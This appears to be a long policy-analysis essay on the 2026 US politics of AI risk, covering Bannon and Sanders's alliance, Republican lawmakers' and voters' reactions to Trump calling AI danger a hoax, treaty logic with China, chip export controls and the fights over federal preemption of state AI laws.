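On 15 September, the day after the hoax posts, Bannon spoke at the Future of Life Institute's gathering in Washington. Bernie Sanders spoke first. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI surpassing human intelligence would "escape human control" and calling the president's ignorance of the issue "truly embarrassing". Bannon then praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". He said they obviously had different opinions of Trump but had to rise above partisanship.

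This tested dr_s's view that loyalty to Trump would come first. Bannon endorsed an account of a danger that Trump had just called a hoax, moments after the person who gave the account had insulted Trump. He could have stayed away, or talked only about jobs and billionaires. The next morning, NPR broadcast an interview in which Bannon explained why he wanted AI development reined in (Inskeep, 2026, *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development needs to be slowed*).

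Bannon, however, had already held his position for at least nine months while Trump promoted the industry. In December 2025 he was warning that Trump's push for a fast, lightly regulated expansion of AI would unite the left and the right against him, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025), which relays an Axios report. He kept that position when Trump attacked the argument directly. But he is the most outspoken of the populist critics, so we can infer little from his firmness about the less prominent ones.

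Bannon and Sanders agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, NPR, 2026) describes their policy proposals as far apart. Sanders planned to introduce a bill within days to ban superintelligent AI. Bannon wanted Trump to take executive action because he thought legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while".

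He was right that Congress is slow, but he was asking for help from a president who had said the day before that there was nothing to fear. Perhaps he hoped to change Trump's mind in private, or thought his audience would accept a demand addressed to Trump more easily than a campaign against him. His plan again depends on one person, the single point of failure that dr_s had warned about. It fails if Trump refuses, and a later president could cancel whatever Trump ordered. Sanders's bill would at least force other politicians to take a position.

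Bannon distrusts the companies as much as Sacks claimed to. He accused their chief executives of wanting the public to carry "all the risk" while they kept the profits. Unlike Sacks, he did not conclude that the risk was made up.

News outlets seem to have reported little of what Bannon said about AI in October and November, or of what his *War Room* colleague Joe Allen said about Trump's posts. There is therefore good evidence that Bannon kept to his position in September, but little evidence that he did afterwards.

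### What Republican lawmakers said

More than a dozen Republicans in Congress told the cable channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, which the channel called "an unusually broad break" with Trump. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relayed the report on 18 September. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax," and suggested that whoever was advising Trump should look at what Anthropic had seen. Ralph Norman, a South Carolina congressman usually close to Trump, also said he didn't see the concerns as a hoax.

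John Kennedy, a senator from Louisiana, came closest to the misalignment argument. He talked about "The Terminator risk", the possibility that AI systems would become something like an independent species, without human values, and "no longer work for us". Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey only wanted lawmakers not to be "cavalier", which commits him to no particular policy. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", a judgement about voters that he could hold even if he doubted that AI is dangerous.

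There were about 270 Republicans in Congress, so a dozen or so is roughly one in twenty. Reporters quote the members who are willing to talk, and those who agreed with Trump had less reason to speak up. Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described other Republicans who dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. They seemed to trust the technology but distrust the biggest companies that make it, so either Trump and Sacks had persuaded them or they had reached the same view on their own.

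The timing also made it easier to disagree with Trump. By mid-September nearly every state had held its primaries, so he could not soon punish anyone by backing a primary rival. Tillis was retiring, and Cramer, Kennedy and Josh Hawley were not up for election that year. Candidates in close races also had reason to keep their distance, because they needed voters who disliked Trump. Susan Collins of Maine called for balancing AI's promise with its risks. Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, went further, saying "we must slow down development of AI".

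Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, agreed with Trump without denying every danger. He treated only the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years as the hoax. He accepted that Congress would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, but ruled out a moratorium. Republicans who wanted modest rules could adopt the same reading without contradicting the president. That reading allows testing programmes and liability laws, but not the prohibition that the alliance's joint documents demand.

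None of these lawmakers had to back their statements with a vote. That week the House passed a bill about the electricity costs of data centres, which did not address the larger dangers, and then left Washington until after the November elections. Hawley had at least put his name to bills with Democrats. For most of the others, the evidence is a sentence or two said to a reporter. A senator can say that AI is dangerous and later vote with Trump, arguing that the particular bill is badly written.

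### Republican voters

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, is the most useful poll from the days just after the hoax posts. Respondents answered separate questions about AI and about Trump, and their answers to the two differ sharply. All figures are percentages.

| Answer | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
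| Approve of Trump as president | 77 | 32 | 4 | 37 |
| Disapprove of Trump as president | 23 | 63 | 95 | 61 |
| Approve of his handling of AI | 40 | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Disapprove of his handling of AI | 18 | 50 | 86 | 52 |
| Not sure about his handling of AI | 42 | 36 | 10 | 29 |
| Put safety first in AI | 73 | 77 | 80 | 76 |
| Put innovation first in AI | 18 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 42 | 60 | 63 | 55 |
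| Think Trump puts safety first | 28 | 9 | 3 | 13 |

Republicans and Democrats were only seven points apart on whether safety should come before innovation. If Republicans had copied Trump's position, far more of them would have chosen innovation. But people give up nothing by choosing "safety" in a survey, and they may be thinking of scams or of children using chatbots when they choose it.

The two parties' voters also gave similar answers about a much more extreme danger. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll, published by Politico on 16 September, in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among Trump voters, 17 percent called this almost certain, the same share as among Kamala Harris voters.

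Concern about AI did not turn into opposition to Trump. Among Republicans, 73 percent put safety first and 18 percent disapproved of his handling of AI, so at least 55 percent put safety first but did not disapprove. Fewer Republicans disapproved of his handling of AI than disapproved of him as president, so the issue had not yet created a new group of Republican critics.

At least 37 percent of Republicans approved of Trump as president but did not say they approved of his record on AI. Most of these people were unsure, and a leader's cue may still persuade them. More than a quarter of Republicans thought Trump put safety first. Some of them may have missed the posts, and others may have believed his claim to be the guardrail.

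Other surveys show that the public was still worried in October, after more than three weeks of Trump's dismissals. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration and Congress took the risks too lightly, and wanted new regulations. The next day, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent held that view. But national figures can't show whether Republicans had become less worried, or whether concern would have been higher if Trump had kept quiet.

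To measure his effect, a pollster would have to ask Republicans the same question shortly before and shortly after 14 September, with little else happening in between. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) comes closest, with a series on whether people view AI favourably. Net favourability is the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one.

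| Group | December 2025 | September 2026 | 1–5 October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 |
| All Americans | not given | −9 | +1 |

Republicans became much friendlier to AI between September and October, moving 16 points, as we would expect if they were following a party cue. The overall change was 10 points, so if Republicans were about two-fifths of the people surveyed, everyone else seems to have moved about 6. The 10-point gap between Republicans and everyone else is a rough upper guess at how much Trump might have added.

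These data cannot isolate Trump's effect, because there are several other possible explanations. The October survey began two days after the White House Accord and continued through the announcement of the new force, so Republicans may have been reassured that Trump was acting, rather than persuaded that there was no danger. The September survey may also have caught a brief rise in fear that would have faded anyway, since Republicans ended up almost exactly where they had been in December. If each survey included around 400 Republicans, random error alone could produce an apparent change of up to about 13 points. Navigator also does not say whether people answered the September survey before or after 14 September.

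Favourability is also a poor measure of support for limits. More than half of Americans told Navigator they used AI every week, and someone who likes using a chatbot can still want governments to ban superintelligence.

Navigator's other findings suggest that opinion on AI did not yet follow party loyalty. Asked which party they trusted on the issue, 44 percent of Americans chose neither or didn't know, compared with 20 percent on immigration and 26 percent on jobs and the economy. Trump's cue may need more time to take effect. Republicans and Democrats once held fairly similar views about climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and they moved apart over many years as their leaders did. A few weeks of polling on AI could not detect a change that slow.

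Democrats and Republicans were already divided over data centres. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times and Siena College poll, published on 15 September, against Trump's claim of a Democratic plot. The poll found that 75 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans opposed building data centres. This 28-point gap is four times the gap on safety, though the questions came from different polls. It may show that opinion on AI divides more by party once the choice becomes specific and local. Even so, nearly half of Republicans disagreed with their president about something he had called a great engine of economic development, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that the data centre companies had dug their own grave.

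Disagreement like this does Trump little harm while voters care more about other things. According to a ranking that Hashim and colleagues cite, AI came 22nd among issues that mattered to voters, about level with crime. A Republican who fears AI but cares more about prices or immigration has no reason to leave Trump over it. His own side seemed to understand this. While he was denouncing the campaign against data centres as a hoax, a political committee he had funded was attacking a Democrat in Colorado for supporting data centres.

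## When the question becomes competition with China

At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon gave much the same account of the danger from AI, then made opposite demands about China.

The Assembly lasted all day and drew several hundred people. It aimed to persuade Congress to work faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Donald Trump was due to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping the following week, and Sanders asked him to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," Sanders said, as quoted in Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

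Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. Curi quotes his list of what China should no longer get, which included chips, black-market chips and stolen technology.

Sanders has several reasons for limiting AI, but only the risk of losing control of it gives him a reason to seek agreement with China. He told the Assembly that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes his objection to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Congress could address much of this without China's agreement, but a system that escaped its makers' control in China would endanger Americans too. In May, his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* called for a treaty and defined superintelligence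 as a mind able to operate "beyond our control". The statement also asked that scientists from both countries be free to share technical information and draw up "redlines" for dangerous behaviour.

Bannon accepts that AI is dangerous, but he also regards the Chinese Communist Party as an enemy and American technology executives as disloyal. A company that sells advanced chips to China confirms both beliefs. Cutting off the chips would hurt both China and the executives, while a treaty would depend on promises from a government he doesn't trust.

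### How much trust a treaty needs

An illustration with invented numbers shows why two people who agree about China's honesty might still disagree about a treaty. Suppose an American values the possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---:|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 0 |
| The United States builds it and controls it | +10 |
| The rival builds it and controls it | −50 |
| Anyone builds it and loses control | −100 |

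If the United States and China race to build advanced AI, each has an even chance of being first. If they sign a treaty and it holds, nobody builds it. If the treaty fails, the United States has stopped and China builds it alone.

Someone might think that whoever builds superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of losing control of it. For that person, racing is worth 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50)) = −24, and a failed treaty is worth 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × (−50) = −52.5. A treaty that holds is worth 0, so the treaty beats racing only if its chance of failing, multiplied by 52.5, is less than 24. It must therefore be more than about 54 percent likely to hold.

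For somebody who puts the chance of losing control at 90 percent, racing is worth −92 and a failed treaty −95. Being cheated is only three points worse than racing, because both nearly always end in the same disaster. A treaty therefore needs only about a 3 percent chance of holding to be as good a choice as racing.

| Chance of losing control | Value of racing | Value of a failed treaty | How likely the treaty must be to hold |
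|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | −24 | −52.5 | 54% |
| 10% | −28 | −55 | 49% |
| 50% | −60 | −75 | 20% |
| 90% | −92 | −95 | 3% |

If *p* is the chance of losing control, signing is worthwhile only if the treaty's chance of holding is more than 0.6 × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*). This threshold falls as *p* rises, so people who argue about whether Beijing would cheat may actually disagree about whether engineers can control the AI. Someone who accepts the misalignment argument can think China will probably break the treaty and still want to sign it.

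Other beliefs besides the misalignment argument can have this effect. A religious conservative might think a superintelligence under perfect American control would be an idol, and just as bad as a Chinese one. The +10 then becomes −50, which makes racing worth the same as a failed treaty. This person should accept a treaty with any chance of holding, even if the risk of losing control is zero.

The example assumes, as MIRI does, that the risk is the same whoever builds the AI. Some safety advocates disagree. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent for an American laboratory and 50 percent for a Chinese one would need the treaty to be about 53 percent likely to hold, almost as high as the threshold for someone who puts both at 5 percent. Advocates who put their hopes in a careful American company may be almost as reluctant to trust a treaty as people who hardly worry about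 misalignment.

### Whether China pulls allies away

People who doubt the alliance fear that its nationalist members will leave once they hear that limits would let China win. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies answered that argument at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He described the government's case for speed as "We must beat China and grow the economy." He said this promised only "a barren life", because Americans would have to "part ways with everything" to beat China, even a happier future for their children and grandchildren.

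Toscano didn't deny that China was a rival, but he argued that Americans compete with China to protect their families and way of life, so a victory that destroyed these would defeat the purpose. This objection would hold even if the United States were certain to win, so a forecast that China is catching up doesn't refute it. The Verge reported that the threat of Chinese dominance swayed almost none of the speakers, and Toscano's institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* six months later.

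Other conservative writers have resisted the argument. The American Mind's *A Manhattan Project for Elite Human Capital* treats beating China as one of technologists' two sales pitches, the other being abundance and a cure for cancer. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* notes that the Chinese public likes AI much more than Americans do, and takes American distrust as a sign that "the spirit of liberty" survives. On that view, matching China's enthusiasm would be a defeat. But essayists and conference speakers, unlike politicians, wouldn't have to explain to voters why China got ahead.

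Bannon provides the best evidence for the fear. At the Assembly he put dealing with China ahead of domestic regulation, and he did not say how anyone would know when the first job was finished. A complete quarantine would require an end to smuggling and theft, and no government could certify that they had ended. A politician who wanted to avoid regulating American companies could use the same sequence to postpone regulation forever. Bannon was not doing that, since he also asked Trump for executive action to slow AI.

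Bannon's reported comments later in the year were mostly about the Chinese half of his programme. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia after reports of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese agent, and he later got his job back. *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace* (Curi, 2026) quotes a text message in which Bannon wrote that it was time to "cut OFF ALL THE CHIPS NOW". *Steve Bannon Angrily Dumps Out of Trump’s White House Tour* (Austin, 2026) reports that on 2 December he broke off his coverage of Trump's tour of the White House to rail against Nvidia.

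Nvidia was in the news, so reporters would naturally quote him about it. He was also attacking someone whom Trump had just called a "Legend", which is more evidence that he doesn't simply follow the president. But his demand would not have slowed American laboratories, which might even have bought the chips that China could no longer get.

The argument about China seems to work better against particular policies than against general hostility to AI. For example, when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called it "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge, according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*.

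The reaction was worse when Sanders brought Chinese and American scientists together at the Capitol in late April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti AI Crusade* referred to his "Chinese allies". One of the scientists, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, called the race an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation. A professor at a leading Chinese university was unlikely to persuade anyone who already suspected Beijing of trying to slow America down.

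The physicist Max Tegmark, who also spoke, tried an argument that conservatives might find easier to accept. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that, when discussing chatbots that harm young people, he said it made "absolutely no sense" to legalise "this kind of evil for profit because China". This is a good argument about chatbots, because protecting American children doesn't require China to do the same, but it doesn't carry over to superintelligence, where China's actions matter a great deal.

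Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* described Sanders as the only prominent politician then calling for serious international cooperation on the danger. A Republican who joined him would have had to side with both a socialist and Beijing. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, but she is also on the left. No Republican of similar standing seems to have called for a treaty.

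### Chip export controls

Training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best ones. The United States can therefore slow China's laboratories by blocking chip sales to them. People who fear misalignment and people who fear China can both support this.

For people worried about misalignment, chip controls limit how many groups can build superintelligence and may reduce the pressure on American companies to hurry. They also give governments practice in tracking chips, which an international ban would require. Republican supporters mostly want to win the competition with China. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Representative Brian Mast of Florida were worried about China eroding America's lead. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish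 lobbying group that endorsed Banks's chip bill, says it wants a foreign policy that "does damage to America's adversaries".

Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that Warren, Banks's partner on the bill, announced their plan in February 2026 after a meeting with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei had long argued for restricting chip sales to China. Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories, so it could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Bruce Yandle's terms, with a moral and a commercial reason to support the restrictions.

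The main provisions of the bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, favour the hawks. According to the Senate Banking Committee's summary (2026), the bill would write into law a ban on selling the most capable chips to foreign adversaries. It would also require the Commerce Department to certify, before other advanced chips could go to those countries, that the chips would not help the buyer's military or reduce America's technological lead. Trusted American companies would also get faster approval for exports to allies. The announcement from Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) includes the hope that "America keeps our edge in the AI race."

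Someone who accepts the misalignment argument has no reason to want the last provision. Faster exports would put more chips in more countries, and by MIRI's reasoning a superintelligence built in an allied country would be as deadly as one built in China. The extra chips would matter less if the allies had agreed to a ban, but they haven't.

By September 2025, Republicans who worried about China had mostly not challenged Trump over chip sales (Axios, *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*, 2025). But by July 2026 lawmakers were moving three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the controls a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking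 Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three measures to the defence bill. They would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The US government was still allowing some sales of the previous generation of chips.

Democrats had also kept up the pressure. While Trump was meeting Xi in September, Warren held a news conference on the visit with Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

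Cass Sunstein's theory would predict this. People who disagreed about why China should not have the chips agreed that it should not have them, and they nearly passed a law restricting a president's dealmaking. The bill's supporters also made it easy for Republicans to back by presenting the ban on the best chips as Trump's own policy. By December, Banks was even calling the bill "SI Overwatch", after Trump's new name for AI.

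IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that the public agreed with them in a Reagan Institute survey published on the day of Scott's approval. By 64 percent to 24, respondents thought chip policy should put stopping a Chinese military advantage ahead of letting American firms sell abroad. By 57 percent to 36, they supported strict limits on selling the most advanced chips to China. Banks told a defence forum that "over 60 per cent" opposed sending the best chips, which fits the first result better than the second. Neither question was about whether Americans should build superintelligence themselves.

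A successful chip ban could make the next agreement harder to reach. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the ban raises America's chance of winning the race from 50 to 90 percent. For the person who puts the risk of losing control at 5 percent, racing is now worth −1.2 instead of −24. For them to prefer a treaty to racing, it would have to be about 98 percent likely to hold, up from 54 percent. For the person who puts the risk at 90 percent, the required likelihood rises only from 3 to 6 percent.

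A chip ban might also make cheating harder, so suppose a rival who broke the treaty would build superintelligence only half the time. The first person would still want the treaty to be 95 percent likely to hold. The second would rather stop than race even if the treaty were certain to fail, because there would still be a fair chance that nobody built superintelligence. The two could campaign together for the chip ban and then oppose each other over the treaty, even though neither had changed their mind.

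Chip controls could still help secure a treaty if American negotiators offered to resume sales in return for inspections of the data centres that used the chips. Bannon's demand for no chips at all would rule out that bargain. Congress might also rule it out if it put the ban into law and was slow to lift it.

### Safety advocates who talk about winning

Some people who worry about misalignment also use the competition argument. AE Studio, a software company that also does research on alignment (preventing misalignment), had been talking to Republican lawmakers for months before Trump won the 2024 election. Its *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) reports that lawmakers took more interest after hearing how little anyone understands the inside of an AI model, and that warnings about Chinese theft and weak security at the laboratories "drove home the urgency". It also reports that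 they liked the idea of a safety research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

AE Studio argues that an American system nobody could control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would. It concludes that the United States has to lead on safety as well as capability to win. AE Studio also hopes for what it calls negative alignment taxes, meaning safety techniques that make a system more useful. If these exist, competition will reward the safer developer.

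The approach got safety advocates into offices where they might otherwise have been ignored. But AE Studio told conservatives that alignment "doesn't require slowing progress", and expected a Republican government to reject safety measures that made American AI less capable. A lawmaker persuaded by this argument has a reason to fund research but not to support a ban. If the research then fell behind, advocates would have to persuade the same lawmaker again, this time that America should stop.

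Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, makes a more limited concession. His group speaks to conservative audiences about both safety and competition. Before the Trump–Xi summit, he told Axios, in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), that America must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength", and that the Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary. This position leaves room for a treaty and lets conservatives support talks without sounding like Sanders, but a hawk can always argue that America isn't strong enough yet.

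### Rivals with a danger in common

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people can keep seeing China as an enemy and still cooperate with it. *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website for their book, compares superintelligence to nuclear war. During the Cold War, each side saw the other as a terrible threat, but both treated nuclear annihilation as a threat of a different kind. The West preferred a world threatened only by the East to one also threatened by nuclear war, so it cooperated with Moscow long enough to set up a direct line between the two capitals and agree on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

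In a similar discussion among readers of AE Studio's post, one pointed out that Ronald Reagan, a firm anti-communist, negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and thought Republicans could accept an agreement with China if it clearly served American interests and could be verified. Another replied that the Soviet Union was liberalising and close to collapse when Reagan dealt with it, and that China is neither. That is fair about Reagan, but the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and signed the first test ban treaty in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet Union was neither liberalising nor close to collapse.

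A larger difficulty is that the Cold War agreements let both superpowers keep their weapons, and their arsenals kept growing for years after the hotline opened. A ban on superintelligence would require each side to have none, and one successful violation might ruin it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to that model and less encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Unlike the convention, MIRI's proposal includes inspectors, and data centres full of advanced chips are harder to hide than a laboratory growing anthrax.

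At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on something much smaller, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither country agreed to slow its AI development. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it. Bessent, who had attacked Sanders in April for inviting Chinese scientists, spent the weekend before the summit working on the channel with Chinese officials. Evidently the administration could talk to China about accidents even though it wanted above all to beat it.

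The nuclear comparison is most persuasive to people who already accept the misalignment argument. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 5 percent may see that as one more risk of competing with China, and a smaller one than losing the competition. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, whereas American and Soviet leaders knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that nuclear weapons could destroy cities.

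## Blocking a law and passing one

The bill against selling advanced chips to China got far partly because its supporters mainly had to agree to oppose the sales. Supporters of a law on superintelligence would have to agree on much more, and since 2025 the allies have been far better at stopping AI laws than at passing them.

### Why refusing is easier

People can stop a proposal together if each of them thinks it is worse than the present law. They don't have to agree on why it is worse, or on what Congress should do instead. To pass a bill, they have to support a single text that says which systems it covers, who inspects them and what happens to a company that cheats. Passing a bill is also harder because it normally has to get past a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, and any of them can stop it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the allies needed 60 senators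 to pass a bill but only 41 to block one.

The allies have no majority of their own, so their bill must also offer something to legislators who would prefer no new rules. The AI industry most often asks for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The table shows, in simplified form, how three groups might compare four possible laws with having no new federal law.

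| Possible law | Group worried about misalignment | Child-safety group | Senators friendly to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws, with nothing in return | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Override state AI laws, but audit the largest labs | Better | Worse | Better |
| Audit the largest labs and keep state laws | Better | No worse | Worse |
| Override only state laws on extreme risks | Worse | No worse | Better |

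Both allies would fight a law that overrode state laws and offered nothing in return, and they win if no law passes. Both could accept audits that left state laws in place, but the industry's supporters would block them. Each of the other two laws would hurt only one ally. The alliance can therefore split even if nobody changes their mind, and the industry's supporters can choose which ally to satisfy.

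### The vote of 99 to 1

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. They put it in the tax and spending bill that Donald Trump was promoting, and used federal broadband money to pressure states that refused to comply.

Budget bills of this kind are exempt from the Senate's 60-vote rule, so 41 opponents were not enough to block one. The 47 Democrats and independents needed four of the 53 Republicans to remove the moratorium. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the Republicans who rebelled. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee could be the fourth, because she wanted states to be able to protect children, and performers whose voices and faces AI can copy.

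The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists opponents outside the Senate, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. The title of another page on the committee's site, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, is close to a definition of Cass Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement. The Teamsters union called the moratorium a disaster for working people. The Institute for Family Studies worried about losing laws against pornographic deepfakes, and the National Conference of State Legislatures objected to federal overreach. Even Encode, an AI safety group, talked about deepfakes and fraud. Of the ten, only Anthropic's Dario Amodei based his argument mainly on how powerful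 AI might become, saying it could change the world within two years.

Conservative activists put pressure on Republicans. Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show to attack an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Many conservatives distrusted technology companies because they believed social media platforms had stifled speech during the pandemic. Others wanted to defend states' rights. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, came closer to the safety advocates' concerns when she warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

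The campaign nearly failed when, on Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, who was leading the effort to keep the moratorium. Under the deal, the moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of performers' likenesses. That night LawAI, a group that studies AI law, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work. On Monday advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, while Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. By the end of the day she had abandoned the deal, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, and she joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium.

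The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban on AI regulation from the bill. That margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because Cruz backed the amendment too once he saw that the ban would fail. The only vote against the amendment came from Thom Tillis, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* reports that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle.

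Blackburn was willing to accept a moratorium that spared the laws she cared about, and changed her mind only after hearing that this one might not spare them. Transformer therefore calls the vote a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and thinks a moratorium limited to state rules on extreme risks would have passed. Mowshowitz likewise thought the decisive opposition had almost nothing to do with the dangers that worried him most. But safety groups had helped build the campaign, and without their work Blackburn might have kept to the deal.

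### Later attempts at preemption

In November 2025 the moratorium's supporters tried to put it in the annual defence bill. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and Paul among the opponents, along with the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas. Congress left preemption out of the text it released on 7 December.

Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. The Associated Press reported that the order directed the administration to list laws for the attorney general to challenge, and that states with such laws could lose broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law more expensive to enforce. Trump could issue the order without Congress, where the allies had twice beaten preemption by denying it votes.

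In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered the states' defenders federal safety rules in return for limits on state law. Their draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report accidents and accept audits by federally licensed organisations. The penalty would have been $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

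The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union answered with a "hard no". Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits but wanted states to keep the lead. His group signed Check My Ads' letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, along with several large unions, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

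The letter's main argument is that nobody can cleanly separate developing AI from deploying it. If a state bars chatbots from helping anyone build a bioweapon, a company has to train its model to refuse, and training is part of development. A company could use the same reasoning against state rules on child abuse images or biased lending. The company might lose in court, but a state attorney general with a small budget might not risk the case.

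### Leicht's argument

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht argues that safety groups built an alliance to stop bad laws and now can't use it to pass a good one. They joined almost everyone who opposed the 2025 moratorium, from Democratic insiders to Breitbart conservatives. Most of these partners are child-safety groups, unions and populists, who Leicht thinks would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules.

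So when the Great American AI Act offered that exchange, prominent safety groups rejected it too. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran ads against Trahan that linked preemption to civil rights violations and school shootings but ignored the bill's safety rules. Leicht expects politicians to conclude that they will face hostile ads if they propose a compromise on AI.

Leicht liked the draft and had argued for a similar bargain in an earlier essay, *The Devil You Know*. The essay called the populists' commitments to safety "incidental" and warned that proposing bills with little chance of passing is very different from governing. It recommended a deal with the Tech Right, which already had influence in the White House. But Leicht concedes that the Great American AI Act would probably have failed whatever the safety groups did. The groups also had a reason to refuse. They expected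 growing public concern to bring them better offers.

The letter supports Leicht's prediction, since unions and child-safety groups did refuse to accept preemption in exchange for audits. The signatories were still willing to bargain, but for more than Leicht's narrow deal would give them. They wanted Congress to offer "far stronger protections" in each area where it overrode state law. That would require a much bigger bill, covering children, workers and civil rights as well as catastrophic risk, and each addition might lose Republican votes.

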